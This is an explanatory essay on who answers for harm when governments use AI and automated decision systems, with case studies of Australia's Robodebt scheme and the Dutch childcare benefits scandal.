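# Who answers for AI that reaches citizens through the state

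## The chain from developer to citizen, and what it means to answer for harm

Governments use AI and older automated software to decide benefit claims, look for fraud and answer questions from the public. Some also pay for their citizens to use a commercial AI assistant. When such a system goes wrong, a family may lose its income, or someone may miss a deadline because a chatbot gave the wrong date. Several parties may have contributed to the harm: the company that built the software, the firm that installed it, the agency that chose it, the official who signed the letter and the minister who answers for the agency in parliament. By 1980, political scientists were already asking who must answer for harm caused by ordinary bureaucracies, and much of today's debate still uses their concepts.

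### The links of the chain

The developer is the company or team that builds the AI model or decision software, often a general-purpose model such as Claude, Gemini or GPT that other firms can use to build many different products. A contractor adapts, installs or runs the system for a public body, the ministry, agency or city that uses it in its dealings with citizens. The public body's front-line officials work with the system's output, and the citizen receives the decision or answer.

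*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same chain for regulated businesses such as banks, running from a developer through one or more deployers to a user and a recipient. In government, the user's role is split between the agency that buys a system and the official who works with it, because the two have different powers and see different things.

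| Link | Controls | Knows | Often cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design, training and updates of the model or software | Limits and faults found in testing | How a particular agency will use it |
| Contractor | Adaptation, settings, data connections, daily running | The technical set-up in this agency | Faults inherited from the model |
| Public body | Whether to use the system, for which decisions, with what checks | The law, the policy and the caseload | How the model works, and risks that suppliers keep to themselves |
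| Front-line official | The single case, sometimes with a power to override | The file, and sometimes the person | Why the system produced this result |
| Citizen | What to submit, and whether to complain | Their own circumstances | Whether software took part at all |

The citizen is often the first to know that a decision is wrong and has the least power over the system behind it. Reed and colleagues find that no single actor further up the chain has a complete picture, and they give reasons why warnings don't reach those further down. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may also not know it has created a risk. And some risks arise when two suppliers' components interact, so they appear only once the system is in use.

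How much of this matters depends on the state's role. The state may build a system itself, with its own staff turning the rules into software. The developer and the public body are then parts of the same government, and no supplier can cite trade secrets to deny the agency an explanation.

More often, the state buys the system. The contract then determines what the agency may inspect, who corrects errors and who pays for them. In the opinion article *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) treats procurement as the moment when a government delegates public authority to a system's design. Santoro would require vendors to demonstrate their safeguards before they win the contract, because an agency has much less leverage afterwards.

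The state can also distribute a company's product, for instance by paying for citizens' subscriptions to an AI assistant. The government then need not decide anything about the individual, who asks whatever they like and gets answers from the company's software. The government has chosen the product and given it some official standing, while the company controls how it behaves and can change that with an update. The state's roles can overlap, since an agency that builds its own chatbot on a company's model is both the builder of the service and a buyer of the model.

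### Accountability, liability and redress

People often use "accountability" loosely to mean good government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Each part of the definition rules something out. Publishing documents is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine them. A developer that posts a safety report on its website has been transparent, but a person whose benefit its software helped to stop still has no right to question the developer. Consultation does not count either, because it comes before the decision and accountability comes after. Bovens requires that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise it is only volunteering information.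 But Bovens avoids the word "sanctions", which would exclude ombudsmen, the officials who investigate complaints against public bodies. In many countries ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but are still effective at getting people compensated.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair harm. Redress is what the injured person obtains, whether a correction, a successful appeal, an apology or money.

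An invented case shows how these come apart. A city's software wrongly stops a tenant's housing benefit for three months.

- The city council summons the head of housing, questions her in public and removes her from the post. No law lets the tenant sue, and nobody repays him. There has been accountability without liability or redress.
- The housing office restores the missing payments as a gesture of goodwill. It owes him no compensation in law, and nobody explains what happened or has to. He has redress and nothing else.
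- A statute makes the contractor strictly liable for defects in its software, which means that he need not prove carelessness. He never learns that software was involved, so he makes no claim. The liability exists, but nobody has had to explain anything and he is no better off.

### How the state differs from a shop

Someone who buys a budgeting app has a contract with the seller. Consumer law usually adds rights that the seller cannot remove in the small print, and a customer who keeps getting wrong sums can cancel and switch to a rival. A person who claims unemployment benefit has usually signed no contract with the agency or with the company whose software it runs. The claimant has bought nothing, so consumer law often will not help, and there is no other agency to take the claim to. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp,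 2021) notes that people dealing with a public administration often have no meaningful options.

The claimant does have public-law rights to ask for reasons, to appeal, or to have a court examine whether the agency acted lawfully. The claimant can also turn to an ombudsman or vote in elections. Few shops face anything comparable, though each of these checks has limits. Ombudsmen can expose bad administration and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. As Bovens describes it, parliament has to put pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the agency. A court that finds a decision unlawful may only tell the agency to decide again, which does not cover the claimant's rent in the meantime. Voters judge a government on everything it has done, and the people harmed by a faulty program may be too few to affect the result.

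These remedies also apply mainly to the public body rather than the developer, which Loi and Spielkamp regard as a serious defect. They argue that if the public can demand an answer from the administrator but not from the company whose aims shaped the software, it gets answerability only in form.

Loi and Spielkamp's objection applies even when the software is good. They imagine a company whose chief executive has sounder principles than anyone in the government and builds them into the product, leaving the public better off than if the company had followed the government's instructions. They still object, because citizens did not choose the executive and cannot hold the company to account. They call the result a benign technocracy. On this view, a low error rate does not settle who is in charge. Readers who value accountability only because it prevents mistakes will find the case less troubling.

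### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Bovens adds the effect of time, since people join a committee, take over rules they did not write, contribute some of their own and leave before anyone sees the results. An organisation's conduct comes from what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

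Computers made this worse well before machine learning. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) revisits a 1996 essay by Helen Nissenbaum, one of its co-authors, which listed four barriers to accountability in computing: many hands, bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and the ownership of software without liability for it.

When the state buys in AI, the people responsible for it work for several organisations, with no common superior who can bring them all together. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how far along the chain an actor can see. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that when suppliers build systems out of separate modules, each firm may take responsibility for the component it directly controls and ignore harm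 elsewhere in the chain. A firm can do this without breaching its own contract.

### Imperfect delegation and the moral crumple zone

The official who works with the system is in a particularly awkward position. Loi and Spielkamp explain it by starting from ideal delegation. A person hands a task to a machine, the machine serves her goal as she intended, and she is fully aware of how relying on it affects her own beliefs. She then remains fully responsible for the outcome. They call anything short of this imperfect delegation, and they describe three forms:

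- *Distributed responsibility*: other people's decisions about training, incentives and deadlines have shaped her reliance on the machine.
- *Induced acceptance*: she relies on a system that serves someone else's goals, because doing without it would cost her too much.
- *Acceptance through ignorance*: she would not use the machine in this way if she understood it.

Loi and Spielkamp give the example of a public-sector hiring official who ranks applicants with software that scans their CVs. Her managers encourage her to use it for every post. They give her little time and poor training, so she does not know that the software is unreliable for the post she is filling. When asked for her reasons, she answers honestly, but no reasonable person should find her answer satisfactory, because she cannot say why the software ranked the candidates as it did. Loi and Spielkamp conclude that accountability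 has failed here and that punishing her would not restore it. They still hold her partly responsible, since she made the decision to delegate.

She may get the blame anyway. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, because the blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank. The operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that should have stayed on. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

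In 2009, ice blocked the sensors that Air France Flight 447's autopilot relied on. The autopilot disconnected, and the plane crashed, killing 228 people. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. They mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing fault and had begun replacing the part.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and headlines focused on the machine and its manufacturer. The harm had emerged slowly, and investigators had already traced the fault by the time the public heard of it. Errors in a benefits system can also emerge slowly, one letter at a time, so a caseworker will not necessarily be blamed as the pilots were.

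The risk is greatest where an agency presents the official as its safeguard. Santoro argues that the "human in the loop" usually reviews outputs at the end of the process, and that these outputs depend on earlier choices about objectives, data and trade-offs. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, a machine-learning system produces risk scores for child welfare screening. A screener can question one score, but has no obvious way to see how the designers weighed the data behind all of them. Reed and colleagues add that reviewers may drift into rubber-stamping, but think the organisation is responsible for preventing this.

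*Reduced perceived discretion, diminished felt accountability, and ineffective gender representation* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI assistance made front-line officials feel less accountable. The experiment had 399 respondents and used short written scenarios. If the effect holds in real offices, adding a human reviewer will help less than agencies hope.

### Does sharing the cause dissolve the responsibility?

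The fact that several parties contributed to a harm does not by itself prevent the law from holding one of them responsible, and courts regularly deal with such cases. If two careless drivers collide and injure a pedestrian, many legal systems let the pedestrian recover the whole loss from either driver and leave the drivers to divide the cost. Legislators are also extending liability along the software chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to the manufacturers of defective components and software. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) makes a parallel objection in philosophy, arguing that writers on joint action are too quick to conclude that individual responsibility must, in principle, fall short.

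Thompson never thought the problem hopeless, and *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) recommends describing the harm more narrowly. After a huge oil spill, it may be impossible to name the person who caused the environmental damage, but quite possible to name those who skipped the usual safety precautions on the well. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them. By the same reasoning, an agency head could have foreseen that an untested program would send some wrong letters, even if no particular one was foreseeable.

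The law can also hold the organisation itself liable, so that the injured person does not have to identify the official at fault. Bovens counts this as one of four strategies. The others make the person at the top answer for everyone, make any member answer for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Thompson accepts legal and financial sanctions against organisations but objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because its members are then all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

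The objection is strongest when it comes to compensation. The tenant in the invented case needs a defendant who is liable and able to pay, and it matters little to him which one. Accountability also requires somebody who knows what happened and is obliged to tell. A generous rule on shared liability does not produce that knowledge, and without it he may be unable to prove his claim. Reed and colleagues therefore want responsibility to depend on each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, with the regulated user still answering first. Thompson would appoint named overseers in advance, with a duty to watch for structural faults and to correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, everyone will know whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the failure.

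### Whom citizens want to answer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, tested which accountability arrangements members of the public would accept. Their 978 respondents, all in China and reporting a basic understanding of AI, imagined that a city's social security bureau was using a company's AI system to calculate a subsidy for them, with staff confirming the amount. The researchers varied who answered for the system (the AI itself, its developers or the officials operating it) and who held them to account (political leaders, experts or citizens). Each respondent read three of the nine possible combinations and rated trust, acceptance and fairness on seven-point scales.

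Officials did best as the accountable party, and the AI system did worst. On trust, officials scored 0.30 points above developers (d = 0.15), and humans of either kind scored 0.10 above the AI (d = 0.03). Citizens were the preferred overseers, 0.12 points ahead of political leaders (d = 0.09) and 0.18 ahead of experts (d = 0.13). These effects are very small. Cohen's d measures a gap in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effects were small partly because nothing went wrong in their scenario, and expect stronger preferences after a real failure. They also warn that the low standing of experts may be particular to China.

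Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) studied reactions to errors in an experiment with 1,098 Chinese citizens. Respondents assigned less blame when the error came from AI or from a decision made with its help. People may want an official to answer for an AI system and still blame everyone involved less when it contributes to a mistake.

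## Robodebt in Australia: the state builds the system itself

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to tell hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients that they owed it money. Many of the debts had no legal basis, and Australians called the scheme Robodebt. Officials at the Department of Human Services, which paid out benefits, devised the scheme, so the state was both the developer and the public body that used it. A court approved the latest settlement only in June 2026.

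### How averaging turned honest reports into debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so recipients report their earnings fortnight by fortnight. The tax office's figures covered a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of an investigation into six people connected with the scheme, sets out how Human Services combined the two:

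1. Take the person's employment income for the tax year.
2. Divide it by 26 and treat the result as the person's income in every fortnight.
3. Compare that figure with what the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the averaged figure is higher, ask the person to explain the difference.
5. If the person cannot show that the report was right, treat the difference as undeclared earnings and demand repayment of the benefit that those earnings would have ruled out.

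Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits, earning nothing and correctly reporting nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore assigns her A$1,000 of income for each fortnight on benefits, a total of A$13,000 that she appears not to have declared. Her debt would be smaller than that, because the department would reclaim only the benefit she would have lost by earning A$1,000 a fortnight. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but she claimed no benefits then, so that error doesn't reduce her debt.

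Income averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many benefit recipients work irregular hours. Peter Whiteford, who reported to the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students are especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

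Robodebt used simple automation, not machine learning. The software divided one number by 26 and compared the result with another, which anybody could have done by hand. It still belongs in a discussion of AI, because a rule-based system can also make errors on a large scale and leave people unsure who must answer for them. A Senate committee makes this connection in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*. When a complex model goes wrong, officials can plead that nobody understood it. That excuse was not available for Robodebt, because the method could be explained in one sentence and government lawyers had spotted the problem before the scheme began.

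### Who had to prove what

Human Services had used averaging before, as a last resort when staff had investigated a case by hand and could not find enough information. Under Robodebt, the department used it if a recipient did not explain the discrepancy. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof. Recipients had to find old payslips and bank statements, although the department had legal powers to obtain them. Reviews went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so a person who received a letter in 2016 might need records from a job that had ended five years before.

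Moving this work to recipients made the scheme affordable. Officials planned 866,857 checks and expected them to save about A$1 billion. If staff had investigated each case by hand, as before, administrative costs would have risen sharply.

When people did not pay, the government deducted money from their later benefits, seized tax refunds and took money from bank accounts. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment approving the latest settlement, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

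### What officials and ministers knew

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy and law. In late 2014, its lawyers warned that the legislation required officials to consider what a person actually earned each fortnight, so averaging might be unlawful. In a February 2015 briefing, officials told Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, that the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison signed the briefing and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

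The papers that followed left out the warning. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told Social Services officials at a meeting on 27 February that there would be no averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell also removed averaging from the draft cabinet proposal and added an assurance that the way income was assessed would not change. The plan still depended on averaging. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March from papers that mentioned no legal risk and stated that no new legislation was needed.

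Some recipients challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn benefit decisions and repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. Beach records that the government continued the scheme despite these rulings and its own legal advice. A person who won at the tribunal could escape a debt, but the system kept sending letters to other recipients.

By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and in January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. Officials at Human Services discussed asking for outside legal advice that month. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concludes that they most likely dropped the idea because Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge, did not want to "scare the horses".

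Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, handled her department's replies to the Ombudsman. She had believed the assurances of 2015 and learned in January 2017 that Human Services had been averaging all along. She then left the 2014 legal advice out of the first reply. When the Ombudsman asked again, she approved a second reply implying that Human Services had changed the plan to meet her department's legal concerns, though she knew it had not. Catherine Halbert, the colleague who supervised the draft, may have believed this claim, since she had taken no part in the 2015 discussions.

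In April 2017, the Ombudsman, an outside watchdog, reported that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. This finding was wrong because the Ombudsman relied on the departments under investigation for its evidence. The scheme continued for another two and a half years. It ended soon after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told ministers in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law.

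Two inquiries disagreed about how much Morrison should have worked out for himself. The Royal Commission, the public inquiry that later examined Robodebt, found that he allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the need for legislation had vanished. The National Anti-Corruption Commission noted that the proposal was one of 51 in a single budget submission and that ministers had to rely on departments to check such things. It rejected the suggestion that Morrison should have realised that the paper was misleading. The Royal Commission also found that Alan Tudge, Minister for Human Services from 2016, abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

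Beach's view is closer to the Royal Commission's. In closing, the judge insists that ministers must inform themselves about the technical and legal complexities of automated systems, and that being responsible "does not mean finding a public servant to take responsibility". The anti-corruption investigation had fuller evidence on the narrow question of Morrison's honesty. Its account of how cabinet works is less reassuring, because it means a minister can approve a scheme affecting hundreds of thousands of people without being expected to compare two short documents.

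### The consultants' undelivered report

In February 2017, Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme's operations, for A$853,859 before tax. Officials had references to debt removed from the draft terms, and the final scope did not cover whether averaging produced accurate debts. PwC had to present its findings to the minister, and Malisa Golightly edited the slides closely. She asked PwC to state, if it agreed, that the online approach was still sound. One PwC partner wondered in an email how far the firm was "selling the message of Malisa" instead of presenting its own analysis.

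The contract required a final report. PwC wrote one, and a draft from late May ran to 106 pages, but the firm never delivered it. Human Services paid both invoices in full. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, neither side has a written record of why PwC did not deliver the report.

The Royal Commission inferred that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had stopped the report because it would damage the department and herself. The anti-corruption investigation cleared Campbell of corrupt conduct. It thought the decision must have come from Campbell or Golightly, out of fear of a leak or a freedom-of-information request. It also found the report no more damning than the slides, which the minister had already seen and which cabinet secrecy was likely to protect. On that account, the decision kept information from the public rather than from the minister. PwC answered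 to its client, which could choose not to receive the report it had paid for.

### The 2021 settlement

Katherine Prygodicz and other recipients began a class action on 19 November 2019. They argued that the Commonwealth had unjustly enriched itself by taking money it had no right to, and had been negligent. They later added claims for punitive damages, alleging that the Commonwealth knew it was acting unlawfully. Separately, the government announced that it would refund what it had over-recovered and cancel the debts based on averaging.

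On 11 June 2021, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million, so the case never reached trial. He called the scheme "a shameful chapter" in the administration of social security and held that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

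That judgement was based on the documents then before the court. The recipients' lawyers had not seen many of the papers that emerged later, so the recipients settled without knowing how strong their case was. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* states that the lawyers had not seen this evidence because it was not relevant to the claims they had brought.

### The Royal Commission

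Australia's new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme in August 2022, led by Catherine Holmes. An Australian royal commission can compel people to testify and produce documents, but it cannot punish them or award compensation. The Robodebt commission had to establish who created the scheme and why, how the government handled complaints and legal concerns, and what human and economic effects the scheme had.

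The inquiry's July 2023 report gave the public the fullest explanation so far. The inquiry also disclosed thousands of documents, including those later used to reopen the class action. In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission: Withnell, Wilson, Halbert, Campbell, Morrison and Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, records that the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

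### Two findings of corruption and no prosecution

In April 2024, a deputy commissioner of the anti-corruption body decided to take no action on any of the six referrals, and complaints followed. The inspector who oversees the body then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. An independent reviewer, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the referrals and decided in February 2025 that all six deserved investigation.

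The investigators heard 39 witnesses in private, including all six people referred. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by misleading Social Services in 2015 and Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four. Withnell argued that any false statements had been made on Golightly's instructions. The Commission found it more likely that Withnell had devised them, and added that Australian law has no general defence of following orders. This is a useful answer to the problem of many hands, at least where a lie can be traced to a particular official.

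Neither case went to prosecutors. The investigators had to be satisfied only on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. The law also bars prosecutors from using what the two told the investigators, which included the most important admissions. Withnell had admitted drafting the changes and knowing throughout that the plan involved averaging. Wilson had accepted that she probably removed the legal advice. The investigators thought that without those admissions, a jury could reasonably doubt what each had known or done.

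A witness who must answer questions needs some protection against self-incrimination, and this protection helped the investigators establish what had happened. But it also left the two officials, who had already retired, facing little more than a published finding.

The investigation also distinguished corruption from serious maladministration. It agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme and answered complaints. The corruption statute does not cover incompetence, though incompetence on that scale can do more damage than a lie.

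### The 2026 settlement

In September 2024, two members of the original class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They relied on documents the Royal Commission had revealed. Mediation in July 2025 produced a new agreement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026.

The Commonwealth agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million. Up to A$475 million of this is for compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. The firm that financed the challenge wanted A$71.25 million of the compensation as its commission, but Beach allowed A$35 million. After the commission and some smaller deductions, about A$439.7 million plus interest remains for the people harmed.

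Most of them can choose between a fixed sum and an individual assessment. The fixed sums depend on what happened to the debt:

| Person's situation | Fixed payment | Proof of further loss |
|---|---|---|
| Debt wholly from averaging, some or all of it recovered | A$1,750 | None |
| Debt later recalculated, and the person had paid too much | A$1,750 | None |
| Debt partly or wholly from averaging, nothing recovered | A$1,000 | Required |
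| Debt later recalculated, and the person had not overpaid | A$1,000 | Required |
| Debt calculated from income details the person supplied | Nothing | Not eligible |

Individual assessment takes longer but can pay much more. It covers financial losses, up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm that followed from a financial loss, and up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Aggravated damages have no cap. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. These people had no claim under the 2021 settlement and must go through individual assessment.

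About 116,000 people registered, or 34.4 per cent of those eligible. Beach declined to treat this as a sign of approval or discontent, since many of those who did not register may struggle with any official process. Like Robodebt, the scheme required people to come forward, and some who could not deal with the Robodebt letters may have missed the later ones too.

The compensation is arriving slowly. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and the first individual payments in mid-2028. The Australian Government's *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* records ministers' promise that the state would not take back any of the money through tax, benefit income tests or other recovery rules. In September, Parliament passed a bill to exempt the payments, according to *Knox Class Action (Facilitation)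 Bill 2026* (2026) from the parliamentary tracker OPAX, but the income tax exemption was to follow in separate legislation.

### Misfeasance in public office

The new settlement added a claim that the 2021 case had lacked: misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that covers deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. Beach sets out four elements, all of which a claimant must prove:

1. The official did something beyond their legal powers.
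2. The official did it while purporting to carry out public duties.
3. The official knew that the act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The official must also have intended harm, known that it was likely, or recklessly disregarded the risk.
4. The act caused the claimant's loss.

The first was easy to prove, since the Commonwealth had conceded that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone. The third would have taken up most of a trial. Carelessness is not enough, so an official who honestly but foolishly thought averaging lawful would have had a defence. Withnell's case shows how hard the third could be to prove. The anti-corruption investigation found that he had deceived colleagues about the plan, but accepted that other officials might already have persuaded him that it needed no legislation, so the deception did not prove that he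 thought the plan unlawful.

The recipients based their claim on the conduct of five senior officials, whom the judgment identifies by their posts. Four were at Human Services, including its Secretary and its Chief Counsel, and one was at Social Services. The recipients asked the Commonwealth to pay on the basis that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work.

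No court has decided whether any of the five committed misfeasance. Beach allowed the recipients to add the claim so that the settlement could cover it, and then had only to decide whether the terms were fair and reasonable. The Commonwealth admitted no liability. Beach said that misfeasance is hard to prove, but that the case grew stronger from 2017, when the scheme's problems were plain. If the recipients had proved it against the officials, Beach thought, making the Commonwealth liable would have been "smooth sailing", because ministers and cabinet had endorsed the scheme. These remarks help to explain why the settlement was reasonable, but they are not findings against anybody.

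### Who pays, and whether settling was an escape

The Commonwealth pays for the settlement with taxpayers' money, and no official or minister has to contribute. In an article on a later automation bill, Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sarah Sacher estimate that putting Robodebt right has cost taxpayers about A$2 billion (Santow and Sacher 2026). In 2015, the government had expected the whole package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Beach calls this arrangement a moral hazard because ministers and departments could take great risks with other people's lives while insulated from the consequences.

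The settlement can look like the state using public money to avoid answering for Robodebt in public. At a trial, senior officials would have faced cross-examination about what they knew. The trial might have produced a ruling on when it becomes reckless to keep using a doubtful automated system, which other governments and claimants could have relied on. The settlement also binds eligible people who neither registered nor opted out, though they will receive nothing. By early March 2026, the court had received 467 objections. The few people who objected to the terms mainly complained that the money was too little for the harm.

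One argument for settling is that the claimants, many of them poor or ill, might have waited years for a result and still lost. They would first have had to overturn the 2021 settlement, then prove what individual officials had been thinking up to eleven years earlier. If they had lost, they would have kept only what they received under that settlement. Even if they had won, the officials would not have had to pay, because the Commonwealth was the only defendant in the class action.

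By 2026, settling was probably right. The Royal Commission had already questioned the main figures in public, so a trial would mainly have added a legal ruling rather than new facts. The criticism applies much more to the 2021 settlement, which closed the case before the crucial documents came out. The later settlement was worth almost five times as much. People harmed by a public system can better judge what their case is worth if an inquiry comes before the settlement.

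### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions across government. Parliament had legislated for them one statute at a time, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorised them, with differing safeguards. The department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, the government again promised a framework, this time as one of its AI safety priorities (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

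Some smaller changes have taken effect. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission legislation, states that a computer system needs express legal authority before it can make a decision under a statute. Officials must consider this early and consult the Attorney-General's Department. The government has also carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on legal advice for budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. The legal advice requirement may matter more than the rule about computer systems. Robodebt's central defect was an unlawful calculation, which that rule would not have exposed while officials were telling cabinet that nothing had changed. An independent lawyer with the full proposal would have had a better chance of finding it.

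Meanwhile, automation is spreading. In June 2026, Santow and Sacher warned that a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would allow automated decisions with few safeguards. Parliament passed the bill in August amid a dispute over automation, as reported by Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*

On 7 September, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to create the missing framework. The bill would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep humans accountable, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It would also generally forbid them to automate decisions that call for discretion. The government was unlikely to support the bill, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), an article on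 Chaney's website. The Attorney-General's Department was still consulting on its own version of the framework more than three years after the Royal Commission reported.

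## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: when the state admits fault and must repair it

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance and works out the final amount after the year ends. From the mid-2000s until 2019, its benefits office demanded large repayments from tens of thousands of parents, often over minor errors, and treated many of them as fraudsters. The office chose some of its targets with a machine-learning model, so the case is closer to present-day AI than Robodebt was. The tax authority set the model's criteria itself, so again there was no outside developer to pursue.

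The government promised generous compensation in 2020, without waiting for a court to order it. By the end of 2025, it had spent about €6.9 billion on redress, and thousands of parents were still waiting.

### How the model chose whom to check

The tax authority introduced its risk-classification model in 2013. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being inaccurate, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect.

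One of the model's features was nationality, which it recorded as "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", according to DutchNews.nl (2021). Applicants without Dutch citizenship scored as a higher risk, DutchNews.nl reported. A low income also raised the score. The yes/no field counted a person with Dutch and Turkish passports as Dutch, so it did not capture the dual nationality that accounts of the scandal often mention, though the tax authority did keep records of people's second nationalities.

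This kind of model can reinforce its own bias. If officials check foreign applicants more often, they will find more errors among them, even if Dutch applicants make just as many. When the model learns from those results, it rates foreign applicants as even riskier.

The official who received a flagged application could not see why it had scored highly. That left no reason anyone could test, so the official had little choice but to look for something wrong. The parent did not know about the score.

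The model did not stop anyone's benefit or calculate a debt, and many parents came under suspicion in other ways. In its *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

### How a small error became a debt for the whole year

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If a parent could not prove she had paid her full share, the benefits office concluded she had no right to any benefit for that year and reclaimed all of it.

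In a hypothetical case, a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000. She is supposed to pay the other €2,000 but can prove she paid only €1,800. Because she cannot prove the remaining €200, the office demands that she repay the full €10,000.

The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing rule for years. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the office could set a repayment in proportion to the error, although Parliament had not amended the statute. The harshness that people blame on the law therefore came partly from how officials and judges had chosen to interpret it.

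### What officials added

After a fraud by a Bulgarian gang became a political scandal in 2013, the tax authority set up teams to investigate childcare agencies and other intermediaries. If a team suspected an agency, officials could stop the benefits of all its customers. In 2014 they did this to about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of these families in 2017.

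The compensation rules give a fuller picture of how officials behaved. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, lists five signs that officials were biased against a parent:

- They stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
- They demanded too wide a range of documents.
- They subjected the parent to a "zero tolerance" investigation.
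- They noticed that papers were missing and did not ask for them.
- They cut or refused the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

Officials could also label a parent's debt as the result of intent or gross negligence. The parent then lost the right to a personal payment plan and might have to repay the whole debt at once.

Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in a 2017 memo that the office had treated the Eindhoven families wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo. She is now the state secretary, or junior minister, in charge of the compensation.

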